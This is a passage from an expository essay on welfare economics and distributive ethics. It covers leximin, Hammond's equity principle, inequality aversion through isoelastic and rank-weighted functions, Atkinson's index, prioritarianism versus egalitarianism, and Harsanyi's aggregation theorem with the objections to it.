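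The economist Peter Hammond took a more direct route in 1976, with a principle that needs no assumption about what we can measure. Suppose a change raises Rosa's utility and lowers Sam's, nobody else is affected, and Sam still ends up at least as well off as Rosa. Hammond's equity principle ranks the result as at least as good as the original state. The principle is appealing because it gives the worse-off person the stronger claim. Combined with strong Pareto and anonymity, it implies leximin.

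Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tess have welfare levels of (4, 100, 100). Rosa rises to 4.3 while Sam falls to 5.5, and then Rosa rises to 4.6 while Tess falls to 5.5. Hammond's principle implies that the result, (4.6, 5.5, 5.5), is at least as good as the original state. Strong Pareto implies that (5, 6, 6) is better still. Rosa has then gained 1 unit, and Sam and Tess have lost 94 each. The same steps would work with a million people in Sam's position and a gain of one thousandth for Rosa.

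The main objection to the principle is that it limits neither the size of the losses nor the number of people who may bear them. The 1977 article calls a strict version of it "extremist" and compares the result to Arrow's dictatorship, except that the power belongs to a rank instead of a particular person. The interests of whoever is worst off always prevail, even against those of everyone else combined.

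A defender could reply that if only levels are comparable, nobody can meaningfully call one person's loss huge and another's gain tiny. That is a fair answer for someone who has no way to compare gains and losses between people. But most people who find the example convincing think they can tell that one person's broken leg is a greater loss than another's scratch.

| Principle | Sum | Maximin | Leximin | Leximax |
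|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong Pareto | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Separability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimal equity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hammond's equity principle | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same ranking if only gains are comparable | Yes | No | No | No |
| Same ranking if only levels are comparable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

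### Assumptions about information as reasons

D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) list the conditions that single out the sum and those that single out leximin. Both rules satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity, and differ only in whether they compare people's gains or their levels of welfare. It would be odd if that difference settled a moral disagreement between a utilitarian and a defender of the worst off, since each may believe that we can compare both. In that case, neither characterisation applies, and the theorem of Gevers and Deschamps allows both rules.

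An invariance condition can reflect ignorance. If we cannot tell who is worse off, our ranking cannot depend on it, and the sum is the best we can do until we learn more. The condition can also reflect a decision to ignore something we know, and then it needs a moral defence that the theorem doesn't provide. D'Aspremont and Gevers considered full comparability the only natural assumption. They recognised that leximin might tempt people because welfare levels seem easier to find out than gains, but they thought this advantage illusory once one makes comparisons between people at all.

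Their later survey goes further, saying that ethical intuitions hardly help us judge invariance conditions directly. It proposes judging these conditions by the social rankings they produce when combined with other principles. This is sensible, but it weakens the theorems as arguments. If somebody accepts invariance to separate shifts only because they like the sum, Milnor's proof gives them no further reason to like the sum.

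Blackorby and colleagues keep the two sorts of assumption apart but still think there are informational grounds for preferring the sum. A curved g requires comparable units of g(U) instead of U, and they find such a scale hard to justify unless g is a straight line. A prioritarian might answer that g expresses a moral judgement about welfare that has already been measured. That answer requires a richer scale than full cardinal comparability, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out, so the dispute again depends on whether welfare has a meaningful zero or some other fixed point.

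Other arguments for the sum don't assume invariance. Ng's *From separability to unweighted sum* (2000) starts from separability and adds an individualist axiom that Ng considers compelling. Blackorby and colleagues use a principle they call incremental equity, under which a gain of a given size is equally good whoever receives it. Moving a unit of utility from Sam to Rosa therefore makes a distribution neither better nor worse, so all distributions with the same total are equally good. Weak Pareto then implies that a larger total is better.

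An advantage of this proof is that its ethical premise is explicit. In their survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that many people will find the premise attractive as a principle of equity, and anyone who thinks a unit matters more to Rosa because she has less will reject it immediately. Yet the sum already implies it. D'Aspremont proves that a rule that adds up utilities in every conflict between two people must add them up in all conflicts. For example, we can get from (1, 9, 14) to (8, 8, 8) by moving 1 unit from Sam to Rosa and then 6 from Tess to Rosa, and a utilitarian has to regard both transfers as neutral.

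## How is aversion to inequality built into a welfare function?

A utilitarian sees no gain in moving a unit of utility from Tess to Rosa, however badly off Rosa is. Anyone who does see a gain probably accepts the Pigou–Dalton principle, which concerns transfers from a better-off to a worse-off person that keep the total the same and do not reverse their order. Under the weak version, such a transfer never makes things worse, and under the strict version it is an improvement. For example, taking 1 unit from Tess in (4, 7, 10) and giving it to Rosa produces (5, 7, 9), which is better under the strict version. The utilitarian sum satisfies only the weak version.

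### Transfers and curves

The principle started as a claim about income. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, developed it from a remark by Pigou and used it to test the inequality measures of his day. One was the mean deviation, the average distance of incomes from their mean. If four people have incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 100, the mean is 40 and the mean deviation is 30. If the second person then gives 5 to the first, both have 15, but the mean deviation is still 30 because one distance shrinks by as much as the other grows. Dalton called it a bad measure for this reason. The standard deviation passed his test, as did the Italian statistician Corrado Gini's mean difference, the average gap between all pairs of incomes.

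Dalton compared unequal incomes to uneven rainfall, which matters to farmers because it reduces their crop. Like Pigou, he reasoned that because each extra unit of income adds less to a person's welfare than the last, total welfare is highest when all incomes are equal, provided that income affects everyone's welfare in the same way.

The same method works on utilities. Separability and its companion principles imply that distributions are ranked by a sum g(U₁) + … + g(Uₙ), but they don't fix the shape of g. The sum satisfies the strict Pigou–Dalton principle if and only if g is strictly concave, meaning that its slope keeps falling as utility rises. If g is the square root, moving a unit of utility from someone at 9 to someone at 4 adds √5 − √4, about 0.24, and removes √9 − √8, about 0.17, so the sum rises.

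Economists usually take g from the isoelastic family, in which each person contributes U^(1−ε) ÷ (1 − ε), or log U when ε = 1. The parameter ε sets the degree of inequality aversion. A marginal unit of utility for a person at level U adds U^(−ε) to the total. If Tess has twice Rosa's utility, a unit for Tess counts half as much as a unit for Rosa when ε = 1, and a quarter as much when ε = 2. When ε = 0, the function is the plain sum of utilities. When ε = 0.5, it ranks distributions by the sum of the square roots of utilities, and when ε = 1, by the product of utilities. The product is often called the Nash function after the mathematician John Nash, who used a product of gains in his theory of bargaining. As ε grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin.

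| Function | A (1, 9, 14) | B (4, 7, 10) | C (6, 6, 6) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (ε = 0) | 24 | 21 | 18 | A, B, C |
| Sum of square roots (ε = 0.5) | 7.74 | 7.81 | 7.35 | B, A, C |
| Product (ε = 1) | 126 | 280 | 216 | B, C, A |
| Gini weights | 46 | 51 | 54 | C, B, A |

The Gini function weights people's utilities by rank instead of applying a concave function to them. With three people, the worst off gets a weight of 5, the next 3 and the best off 1, so B scores (5 × 4) + (3 × 7) + (1 × 10) = 51.

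Within the isoelastic family, A ranks first when ε is below about 0.46, B when ε is between about 0.46 and 2.2, and C when ε is higher. So two people who both care about inequality can still rank the three states differently.

The argument for this family of curves is that multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number should not change the ranking. If all utilities are positive, this means the value of an extra unit to Rosa relative to one to Tess can depend only on the ratio of their utilities. Among smooth curves, this holds only if the value of an extra unit is proportional to U^(−ε).

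A stronger transfer principle also narrows the range of ε. Under the principle of proportional transfers, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even some wasteful transfers are improvements. If Tess has 40 and Rosa has 10, Tess might give up 0.4 and Rosa receive only 0.1, so each amount is 1 per cent of what that person has. An isoelastic function ranks small transfers like this as improvements only if ε is above 1.

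### Atkinson's index

Dalton proposed to measure inequality by dividing the total welfare people would have if their combined income were divided equally by their actual total welfare. If welfare is the logarithm of income, incomes of 10 and 40 give a ratio of about 1.07. If both people were a hundred times richer, the ratio would fall to about 1.03, although one would still have four times as much as the other. The ratio also changes if we add a constant to everyone's welfare.

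Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, avoided both problems by expressing the loss in terms of income. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, but Aaberge and colleagues (2017) recall that Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his own paper.

Atkinson's index is the proportion by which the equally distributed equivalent falls short of the mean income. The equivalent is the income that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Suppose two people have incomes of 10 and 40, and ε = 0.5, so that welfare depends on the sum of the square roots of their incomes. The square roots add up to about 9.49, so two equal incomes must have square roots of about 4.74 each, which makes the equivalent 22.5. The mean income is 25, so the index is 10 per cent.

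| ε | Equally distributed equivalent | Atkinson's index | Of £1 taken from the richer person, how much must reach the poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 0.10 | 50p |
| 1 | 20 | 0.20 | 25p |
| 2 | 16 | 0.36 | 6p |

With ε = 1, a total of 40 shared equally between two people is as good as a total of 50 split 10 and 40. Someone who would not give up that much of the total for equality should choose a lower ε.

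The last column comes from a thought experiment that Atkinson used to help people choose ε. Money is carried from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and people judge how much can leak before the transfer stops being worthwhile. For a small transfer, the share that must arrive is the ratio of the poorer income to the richer, raised to the power ε. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, works through a case where one person has twice the other's income. A judge with ε = 1 accepts a loss of up to 50 cents in the dollar, and one with ε = 0.2 accepts only up to 13 cents.

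The equivalent equals the mean times one minus the index, so we can compare changes in the index with growth in income. If the index rises from 0.25 to 0.30, mean income must rise by about 7 per cent to keep the equivalent unchanged. Creedy also explains the index by comparing it to dividing a cake between two people. With ε = 0.5, an index of 0.25 represents about as much inequality as giving one of them 93 per cent of the cake.

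### Rankings that do not depend on ε

Some comparisons give the same result for every ε. A Lorenz curve plots the share of total income that goes to the poorest 10 per cent of people, the poorest 20 per cent, and so on. According to Census Bureau figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the poorest fifth in the United States received 3.7 per cent of income in 2006, and the poorest four fifths received 50.6 per cent. If everyone had the same income, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The Gini index is twice the area between that diagonal and the curve.

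Suppose two distributions have the same total and the same number of people, and one Lorenz curve lies above the other wherever they differ. Then every sum of g(income), where g rises at a decreasing rate, ranks the distribution with the higher curve first. We can also turn the distribution with the lower curve into the other using only Pigou–Dalton transfers and swaps of who holds which income. For example, (15, 25, 60) has running totals of 15, 40 and 100, and (10, 20, 70) has 10, 30 and 100. Taking 10 from the richest person in the second distribution and giving 5 to each of the others produces the first, so everyone who accepts the transfer principle must prefer the first.

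When the curves cross, the ranking can again depend on ε. The running totals of (8, 30, 62) are 8, 38 and 100, which start below those of (10, 20, 70) and then rise above them. With ε = 1, (8, 30, 62) is better, because its product is 14,880 against 14,000. With ε = 2, (10, 20, 70) is better, with an equivalent of about 18.3 against 17.2.

Creedy observes that crossing curves are more common in practice, and that Atkinson's ranking of countries changed substantially as he raised ε. Rankings can also change with the choice of inequality measure. In an example from *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank text, the Gini index is higher for one distribution (0.282 against 0.280), but Atkinson's index with ε = 1 is higher for the other (0.132 against 0.127).

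The economist Anthony Shorrocks extended the criterion in 1983 to distributions with different totals, as Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) note. The extended test compares running totals of amounts rather than shares. For A, B and C, those totals are (1, 10, 24), (4, 11, 21) and (6, 12, 18). In each pair, the state with the higher first total has the lower last total, so a general dislike of inequality combined with the Pareto principle does not rank any two of the three states.

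### Money or welfare?

A social welfare function may value an extra pound less when it goes to a richer person, for two reasons. The pound may add less to that person's welfare, and a given gain in welfare may matter less when it goes to someone better off. Only the second reason involves aversion to inequality of welfare itself.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their income. A utilitarian adds up these utilities. For incomes of 10 and 40, the equally distributed equivalent income is then 22.5, and a small transfer to the poorer person is justified if at least half of each pound arrives. Someone who adds up the square roots of utilities instead is adding up fourth roots of income, which corresponds to ε = 0.75 over incomes. The equivalent income falls to about 21.2, and a transfer is justified if about 35p of each pound arrives.

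Two people can therefore use the same ε for incomes but disagree about ethics. One might be a utilitarian who thinks that utility is the logarithm of income. The other might think that every pound adds the same amount to welfare, but that gains in welfare matter less when they go to people who are better off. They will agree about taxes but disagree about who should get a treatment whose benefit to each patient is already known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the utilitarian's version of Atkinson's index reflects an empirical fact about money, and it seems a misnomer to call it an ethical measure.

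### Priority or equality

The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a parent with two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. Moving to the city would get the handicapped child special treatment, while moving to a suburb would benefit the healthy child considerably more. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the handicapped child. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguishes two views that could support this judgement.

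Some egalitarians think it is bad in itself that, in Nagel's example, a handicapped child is worse off than their sibling. Prioritarianism, which Parfit calls the Priority View, holds instead that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, regardless of how others are doing. In Parfit's phrase, utility has "diminishing marginal moral importance". The handicapped child would therefore have just as strong a claim without a sibling. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

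Parfit's main reason for separating prioritarianism from egalitarianism is the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it is good in one respect even when it helps nobody. A disaster that blinded every sighted person would then make the world better in one way. Parfit expects many people to find this impossible to believe, and prioritarians need not believe it.

Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can reply that levelling down is worse all things considered. Parfit (2012) does not think this is enough, because a theory can reach acceptable verdicts and still be wrong about which facts count in favour of an outcome. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, though he would not blind anybody. His *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that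 egalitarians can resist the objection.

The dispute over levelling down is about the reasons for ranking one distribution above another, but a welfare function gives only the ranking. All four functions in the first table, including the Gini function, rank (4, 7, 10) above (4, 4, 4). None of them ever ranks a distribution higher after levelling down, so the objection cannot decide between them.

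Separability does affect the verdicts. Suppose a policy would raise Rosa from 4 to 5 and lower Sam from 10 to 8. By the sum of square roots, Rosa's gain is worth 0.24 and Sam's loss 0.33, so the policy is a mistake whatever Tess's welfare is. By the Gini function, the verdict depends on Tess's welfare, even though the policy doesn't change it. If she has 20, Rosa's weight is 5 and Sam's is 3, and the score falls from 70 to 69. If she has 6, she ranks between them, Sam's weight drops to 1, and the score rises from 48 to 51.

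An egalitarian can accept this, because inequality is a relation among all three people. The distinction between egalitarian and prioritarian views is not perfectly sharp, since the philosopher Lara Buchak defends rank-weighted functions on grounds she calls prioritarian.

Parfit also imagines a divided world, in which two halves of humanity do not know of each other. Either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. Many people prefer the equal world. Egalitarians who object only to unjust treatment cannot explain this preference, because nobody has treated anybody unjustly. Prioritarians can, but only if they give the worse off enough weight. With ε = 1, the unequal world is as good as everyone having about 141, so it is slightly better than the equal one. With ε = 2, it is as good as everyone having about 133, so it is worse than the equal one.

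### Where is zero?

If we add 10 to everyone's utility in every state, the sums of square roots become 12.57 for A, 12.34 for B and 12.00 for C, so the square-root function now ranks A first instead of B. The product also switches to A, with 5,016 for A, 4,760 for B and 4,096 for C. Rosa's utility in A rises from one-fourteenth of Tess's to just under half, so A looks less unequal than before. Like the product, every isoelastic function with ε above 0 therefore needs a justified zero point.

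The choice matters most at low levels of welfare. The product of (0, 1000, 1000) is zero, so ranking by product puts it below (1, 1, 1). For any ε of 1 or more, no benefit to others can make up for one person at zero. If zero marks a life barely worth living, some people may have negative welfare, which has no real square root or logarithm.

One reply is to set each person's zero at the utility they would have without an agreement, as Nash did for bargaining. When utilities are positive, ranking by their product is the only method that satisfies weak Pareto and anonymity and gives the same ranking when each person's utilities are multiplied by a separate positive number. The proof applies Milnor's argument for the sum to logarithms. Multiplying Rosa's utility by a number adds a constant to its logarithm, so the ranking must stay the same when a separate constant is added to each person's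 logarithms. It must therefore follow the sum of the logarithms, which gives the same order as the product.

The drawback of doing without a common unit is that only proportional changes count. Doubling Rosa's utility from 1 to 2 exactly offsets halving Tess's from 14 to 7. That may be fair between two parties to a contract, but it is harder to accept as a general view of welfare if people's utilities are comparable.

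Rank weights avoid the zero problem. Adding 10 to everyone raises every Gini score by 90, so the order stays C, B, A. The wider generalised Gini family allows any weights that never fall from the best off to the worst off. A ranking that satisfies Pareto, anonymity, continuity and the weak Pigou–Dalton principle belongs to this family exactly when it meets one further condition. If two distributions put people in the same order, giving the same list of additions to both must not change how they compare, provided that better-off people never receive smaller additions than worse-off people.

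The proviso allows the function to favor equality. Under the weights 5, 3 and 1, C beats B by 54 to 51. If we add (1, 2, 3) to both, C still wins, by 68 to 65. If we instead add (3, 2, 1), B becomes (7, 9, 11) and C becomes (9, 8, 7), and B wins by 73 to 68. The ranking reverses because this addition reduces the inequality in B and creates inequality in C.

Without that condition, the larger family of min-of-means functions is possible. Suppose a ranking is continuous, satisfies weak Pareto, and stays the same when everyone's unit or zero changes in the same way. Suppose also that the average of two equally good utility vectors is at least as good as either. Then the ranking can be represented using a fixed set of lists of weights, with each list adding up to 1. A distribution's score is the lowest weighted average that any list gives it. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved the corresponding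 theorem for choice under uncertainty in 1989.

Anonymity requires the set to include every reordering of each list. If the set contains only equal weights, the function is the utilitarian average. If it contains every possible list, the function is maximin. If it contains the six reorderings of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the lowest average is the one with the largest weight on Rosa when she is worst off, and the result is the Gini function.

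### Small inequalities and large ones

Parfit gave no rule for how much priority the worse off should have and told prioritarians to use their judgement. Nebel and Stefánsson (2022), in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, argue that judgements about small cases can commit people to extreme views about large ones. They adapt a result about risk that the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000.

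A seemingly mild aversion to small inequalities can imply an extreme aversion to large ones. Suppose we would rather have Ann and Bob both at the same level than have Ann 0.9 lower and Bob 1 higher, whatever that level is. The equal distribution has only a tenth of a unit less in total. But if we rank distributions by a sum of g(U), where g never gets steeper as U rises, we must also prefer equality to having Ann 8 units lower, however much higher Bob is.

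The reason is easiest to see with a loss of 0.5 in place of 0.9.

1. At level 100, the preference implies that the unit from 100 to 101 is worth less than the half unit from 99.5 to 100.
2. At level 101, it implies that the unit from 101 to 102 is worth less than the half unit from 100.5 to 101. Since g never gets steeper, that half unit is worth at most half of the whole unit from 100 to 101.
3. So each unit is worth less than half the one before it, and all the units above 100 together are worth less than twice the first.

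Everything Bob could ever gain above 100 is therefore worth less than the single unit that takes Ann from 99 to 100.

Nebel and Stefánsson show that the natural reply, letting the preference fade as people become very well off, helps less than one might expect. If we refuse to trade a loss of 0.75 for a gain of 1 at every level up to 100, we must still prefer two people at 75 to one at 55 and the other at 1.67 million.

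A prioritarian might also say that words like "small" mean nothing for units of welfare. Nebel and Stefánsson respond with a version for isoelastic functions that uses percentages. Suppose we refuse to let Ann lose a certain percentage of her welfare so that Bob can gain 1 per cent of his. Because only ratios of welfare matter to these functions, if we refuse at one level of welfare, we must refuse at every level. Each such refusal requires ε to be at least a certain value.

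| Loss to Ann that we refuse | Lowest ε that supports the refusal | Loss to Ann that no gain to Bob can then outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 per cent | about 1 | almost everything she has |
| 0.95 per cent | about 5 | 15 per cent |
| 0.9 per cent | about 11 | 7 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | about 96 | 0.7 per cent |

Nebel and Stefánsson think it is no less reasonable to refuse the trade at 0.95 per cent than at 0.99. If so, prioritarians have a problem, but a prioritarian with ε = 1 or 2 can accept the trade. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so a prioritarian should be almost utilitarian about tiny differences and far from utilitarian about large ones. The large cases also seem easier to judge. Nebel and Stefánsson grant that prioritarians can reply this way, but think the reply takes away much of prioritarianism's appeal. They add that anyone who distrusts all such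 intuitions has no basis left for choosing ε.

Their argument also applies to money, and so to utilitarians. Suppose a utilitarian favors equal wealth only because money has diminishing utility, and prefers two people with equal wealth to one with $1,000 more and the other with $500 less, at every level up to $100,000. That utilitarian must also prefer two people with $75,000 to one with $67,000 and the other with $17 trillion. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a utilitarian prefers equality in the first case only when the two people have less than $1,000 each. Someone who prefers it at $100,000 must have another reason, such as envy or a sense of unfairness.

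Rank-weighted functions avoid this version of the problem, because their weights do not depend on anyone's absolute level of welfare. If Rosa and Sam are the whole society and we refuse to let Rosa lose 0.5 so that Sam can gain 1, Rosa's weight must be more than twice Sam's, which has no alarming consequences. But a similar problem arises in large populations. Suppose we rank 10,000 people by welfare and refuse to let anyone lose 0.9 so that the person ranked just above can gain 1. Each person's weight must then be at most nine tenths of the weight of the person just below. By the middle of the ranking the weights are almost zero, and we must prefer equality to a world where half the people are 2 units worse off and the other half gain more than 10²²⁹ units each.

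Egalitarians can deny that they care about inequality between neighbours in the ranking. The ordinary Gini function mostly fits this view, because its weights are the odd numbers and neighbours in a large population have almost equal weights. The exception is at the top, where the best-off person has a weight of 1 and the second best-off has 3. The function therefore supports refusing the small trade between the two richest people but not between two of the poorest, although it is strange for an egalitarian to be most concerned about inequality among the richest.

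Nebel and Stefánsson also try a function proposed by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from average welfare. It is less separable than the Gini family but leads to a similar dilemma. Suppose two people are 100 units above two others, and we refuse to raise one of the worse-off pair by 1 if that lowers the other by 0.99. The multiple must then be at least 0.88. With that multiple, the function ranks four people at zero above three at zero and one at any higher level. Levelling down can therefore be an overall improvement under Rescher's function, which it never is under the Gini function.

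## Does rational choice under risk require adding up utilities?

Milnor's proof derives the rule of adding up utilities from a limit on what we can compare between people, and incremental equity comes close to assuming that rule. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi started instead from how a rational person chooses when the outcome is uncertain.

### Measuring utility with lotteries

A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a known probability. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed when a utility function can describe a person's choices among lotteries. The person, say Rosa, must rank all lotteries consistently, and her ranking must not jump when probabilities change slightly. Her ranking must also satisfy independence, which means that if she prefers lottery p to lottery q, she also prefers a coin toss between p and a third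 lottery r to a coin toss between q and r. If her ranking meets these conditions, we can give each outcome a utility so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose Rosa is indifferent between 36 loaves for certain and an even chance of 144 loaves or none. If we give no bread a utility of 0 and 144 loaves a utility of 12, then 36 loaves must have a utility of 6. The square root of the number of loaves fits these choices. If utility were equal to the number of loaves, Rosa would prefer the gamble, because its expected utility would be 72 and that of the certain loaves would be 36. We can change only the unit and the zero point of Rosa's scale, so her choices alone give a cardinal utility, but they don't make it comparable with Sam's.

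### Choosing a society without knowing your place in it

In 1953 Harsanyi imagined an observer who must choose a society and has an equal chance of being each of its members. Harsanyi thought this choice captures the moral point of view because it gives everyone's interests the same weight. If the options are A (1, 9, 14), B (4, 7, 10) and C (6, 6, 6), and the utilities are comparable, the observer's expected utility is the average, which is 8 in A, 7 in B and 6 in C. A rational observer chooses A. With a fixed population, ranking by the average gives the same order as ranking by the sum.

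In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, a choice of principles behind a "veil of ignorance", but reached the opposite conclusion. He thought that people behind the veil would have no basis for putting a probability on any position, that they would be choosing once and for all, and that some positions might be intolerable. They should therefore choose as if they were going to get the worst position, which favours C. Rawls applied this rule to what he called primary goods, such as income and opportunities, and not to utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists took some time to notice this difference. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that Rawls mentioned Harsanyi by name only briefly, in a footnote.

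Harsanyi replied that maximin is a terrible guide to risky choices. Someone following it who had a dull, badly paid job in New York would have to turn down a much better one in Chicago, because the plane there might crash. Rawls recommended maximin only for choices behind his veil of ignorance, so the example doesn't refute him. But Rawls himself stipulated that people behind the veil don't know the probabilities. Harsanyi's observer assumes an equal chance of being anyone as a way of treating everyone alike, so the observer doesn't need evidence that the chances are equal.

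The observer may still end up as Rosa, with a utility of 1. Harsanyi's rule gives everyone the same chance at the start but does not protect against extreme inequality in the result, whereas maximin protects the worst off.

### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, did without the imaginary observer. He assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society does so too, and that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is also indifferent. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of the utilities that describe people's choices:

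W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b.

If society must also prefer a lottery that somebody prefers when nobody objects, all the weights are positive.

The proof is short for two people if, for each pair of utilities we need, some outcome yields that pair. Pareto indifference implies that society's score W for a lottery can depend only on Rosa's and Sam's expected utilities. Let W(0, 0) = 0, W(1, 0) = a and W(0, 1) = c.

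1. An even chance of (8, 0) or (0, 0) gives Rosa an expected utility of 4 and Sam 0, so it is as good as (4, 0). Therefore W(8, 0) is twice W(4, 0). Using other probabilities in the same way shows that W(U, 0) = aU for any U, and likewise W(0, U) = cU.
2. An even chance of (8, 0) or (0, 14) gives expected utilities of 4 and 7, so it is as good as (4, 7).
3. Society's score for that lottery is the average of 8a and 14c. Therefore W(4, 7) = 4a + 7c.

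The same steps work for any other pair.

The theorem rules out aversion to inequality in these utilities. Suppose an impartial society ranks (9, 1) and (1, 9) equally. A coin toss between them gives each person an expected utility of 5, so by Pareto indifference it is as good as (5, 5). But if society maximises expected utility, a toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either one, so (9, 1) must be as good as (5, 5). Someone who ranks distributions by the product of utilities gives (9, 1) a score of 9 and (5, 5) a score of 25, and so has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

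The weights on people's utilities remain undetermined, and equal weights are meaningful only if those utilities are measured on a common scale. Blackorby and colleagues obtain the unweighted sum by requiring anonymity and applying the rule to many utility profiles instead of one.

### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Sen and the economist John Weymark accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. The utilities in the theorem are whatever numbers describe choices among lotteries, whereas a utilitarian wants to add up welfare. The two scales rank risk-free outcomes the same way, but the gaps between the outcomes may differ in size.

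Suppose the figures for A, B and C measure welfare, and that each of the three people has a lottery utility equal to the square root of their welfare. They are then cautious about risk. For example, each is indifferent between 4 units of welfare for certain and an even chance of 16 units or none. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is the sum of the square roots of welfare, which ranks B above A. A utilitarian who adds up welfare ranks A above B. Harsanyi's theorem still holds, but the ranking it gives here is prioritarian.

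Weymark added that even the plus signs are only a matter of notation, as they were for Bergson and Samuelson's ordinal utilities.

Harsanyi asked why, if Sen agreed that society should maximise a weighted sum of lottery utilities, he refused to call this utilitarian. Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi calling the refusal an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". His answer is good only if there is no other scale of welfare. If there is one, the choice between A and B depends on which scale we add up.

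Greaves defends Harsanyi by doubting that earlier utilitarians had a definite scale of well-being in mind. She compares "well-being" to "big" as applied to cubic packages. Everyone knows which of two packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. If "well-being" was similarly indefinite, as Greaves tentatively thinks, Harsanyi was making the word precise and did not confuse two different quantities.

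John Broome also doubts that we have a clear intuitive concept of how much better one thing is than another. In *Utilitarianism and expected utility* (1987), he reinterprets the theorem as being about what is good for people. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he calls the usual Pareto principle "an ill-begotten hybrid", because it links what people prefer to what is good overall. If we replace preferences with each person's good, and define the sizes of gains so that they balance correctly in lotteries, the theorem implies that the general good is the sum of people's good. Prioritarianism then becomes hard to state, because the measure may already include any extra importance of gains at low levels of welfare.

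Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen without redefining welfare. They assume a utilitarian who already has a scale of welfare, ranks riskless outcomes by adding it up, and can extend this ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of lottery utilities must then give the same ranking of riskless outcomes. Over a wide enough range of outcomes, the two sums can agree only if each person's lottery utility is a straight-line function of their welfare. Lottery utility therefore measures welfare, and anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

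The cautious people above show what goes wrong otherwise. A coin toss between welfare levels (16, 0) and (0, 16) gives each of two people an expected lottery utility of 2, the same as (4, 4), so both are indifferent. Under Harsanyi's conditions, the utilitarian must be indifferent too. But a utilitarian has to prefer the toss, because total welfare is 16 whichever way the coin lands and only 8 in (4, 4).

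This answers Sen's charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism. But it doesn't commit anyone to utilitarianism, since someone who finds such caution reasonable can conclude that utilitarians should reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that Harsanyi's conditions may be wrong on their merits, and think this is the objection worth discussing.

### Is a coin toss fairer?

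The economist Peter Diamond raised such an objection in 1967. Suppose Rosa and Sam both want an indivisible prize worth one unit of utility to whoever gets it. An impartial society ranks (1, 0), where Rosa gets the prize, and (0, 1), where Sam does, equally. If it maximises expected utility, it must also rank a coin toss between them no higher than giving the prize to Rosa. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Sam a chance.

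Broome added a case in which the same coin decides whether both people win or both lose. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey 2006) compares the three options.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities (Rosa, Sam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa gets the prize | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| They toss for the prize | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Both win or both lose | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) |

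Intuitively, the last option is the best and the first is the worst, but Harsanyi's sum ranks all three equally. If we look only at final distributions, giving Rosa the prize is as good as tossing for it, because one person ends up with 1 and the other with 0 either way. If we look only at expected utilities, tossing for the prize is as good as a toss in which both win or both lose.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that we should follow "higher standards of rationality" when we act for other people than in our private affairs. Sen did not believe a higher standard had to mean the independence condition. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) suggests that a higher standard could mean greater caution. Harsanyi's theorem rules this out, because under it society cannot prefer a certain amount to a gamble if each person is indifferent between the two.

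Broome defends expected utility by including fairness in the description of the outcome. Losing a fair toss is different from never having had a chance, so the two outcomes we wrote as (1, 0) are not the same. This removes the conflict, but Fleurbaey notes that independence loses much of its force if the history of an outcome can always change its value.

Fleurbaey also thinks the intuition is weaker than it looks. Suppose a machine will award the prize, and the winner's name is already printed on it. An impartial judge who can read the name doesn't care whether it is Rosa's or Sam's, and covering the name should make no difference. A coin is a machine of this sort, because the way someone throws it determines how it lands. People may object to giving Rosa the prize because they suspect she is "the niece of the king's butler". That objection disappears if an earlier toss chose her.

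That seems right about the prize itself. But someone who thinks Sam is owed a chance will still want to know whether the earlier toss took place, which is a fact about the past and not about the distribution of utilities.

### Prospects or outcomes?

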